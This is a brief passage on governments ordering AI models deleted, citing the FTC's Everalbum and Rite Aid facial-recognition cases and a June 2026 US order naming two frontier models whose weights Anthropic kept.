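Governments have ordered the deletion of less powerful AI. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. It imposed a similar requirement on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023. Both were national consumer-protection cases about how companies had obtained or used people's data.

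The US order of June 2026 named two frontier models, but Anthropic kept the weights, and no international body took part in the decision.
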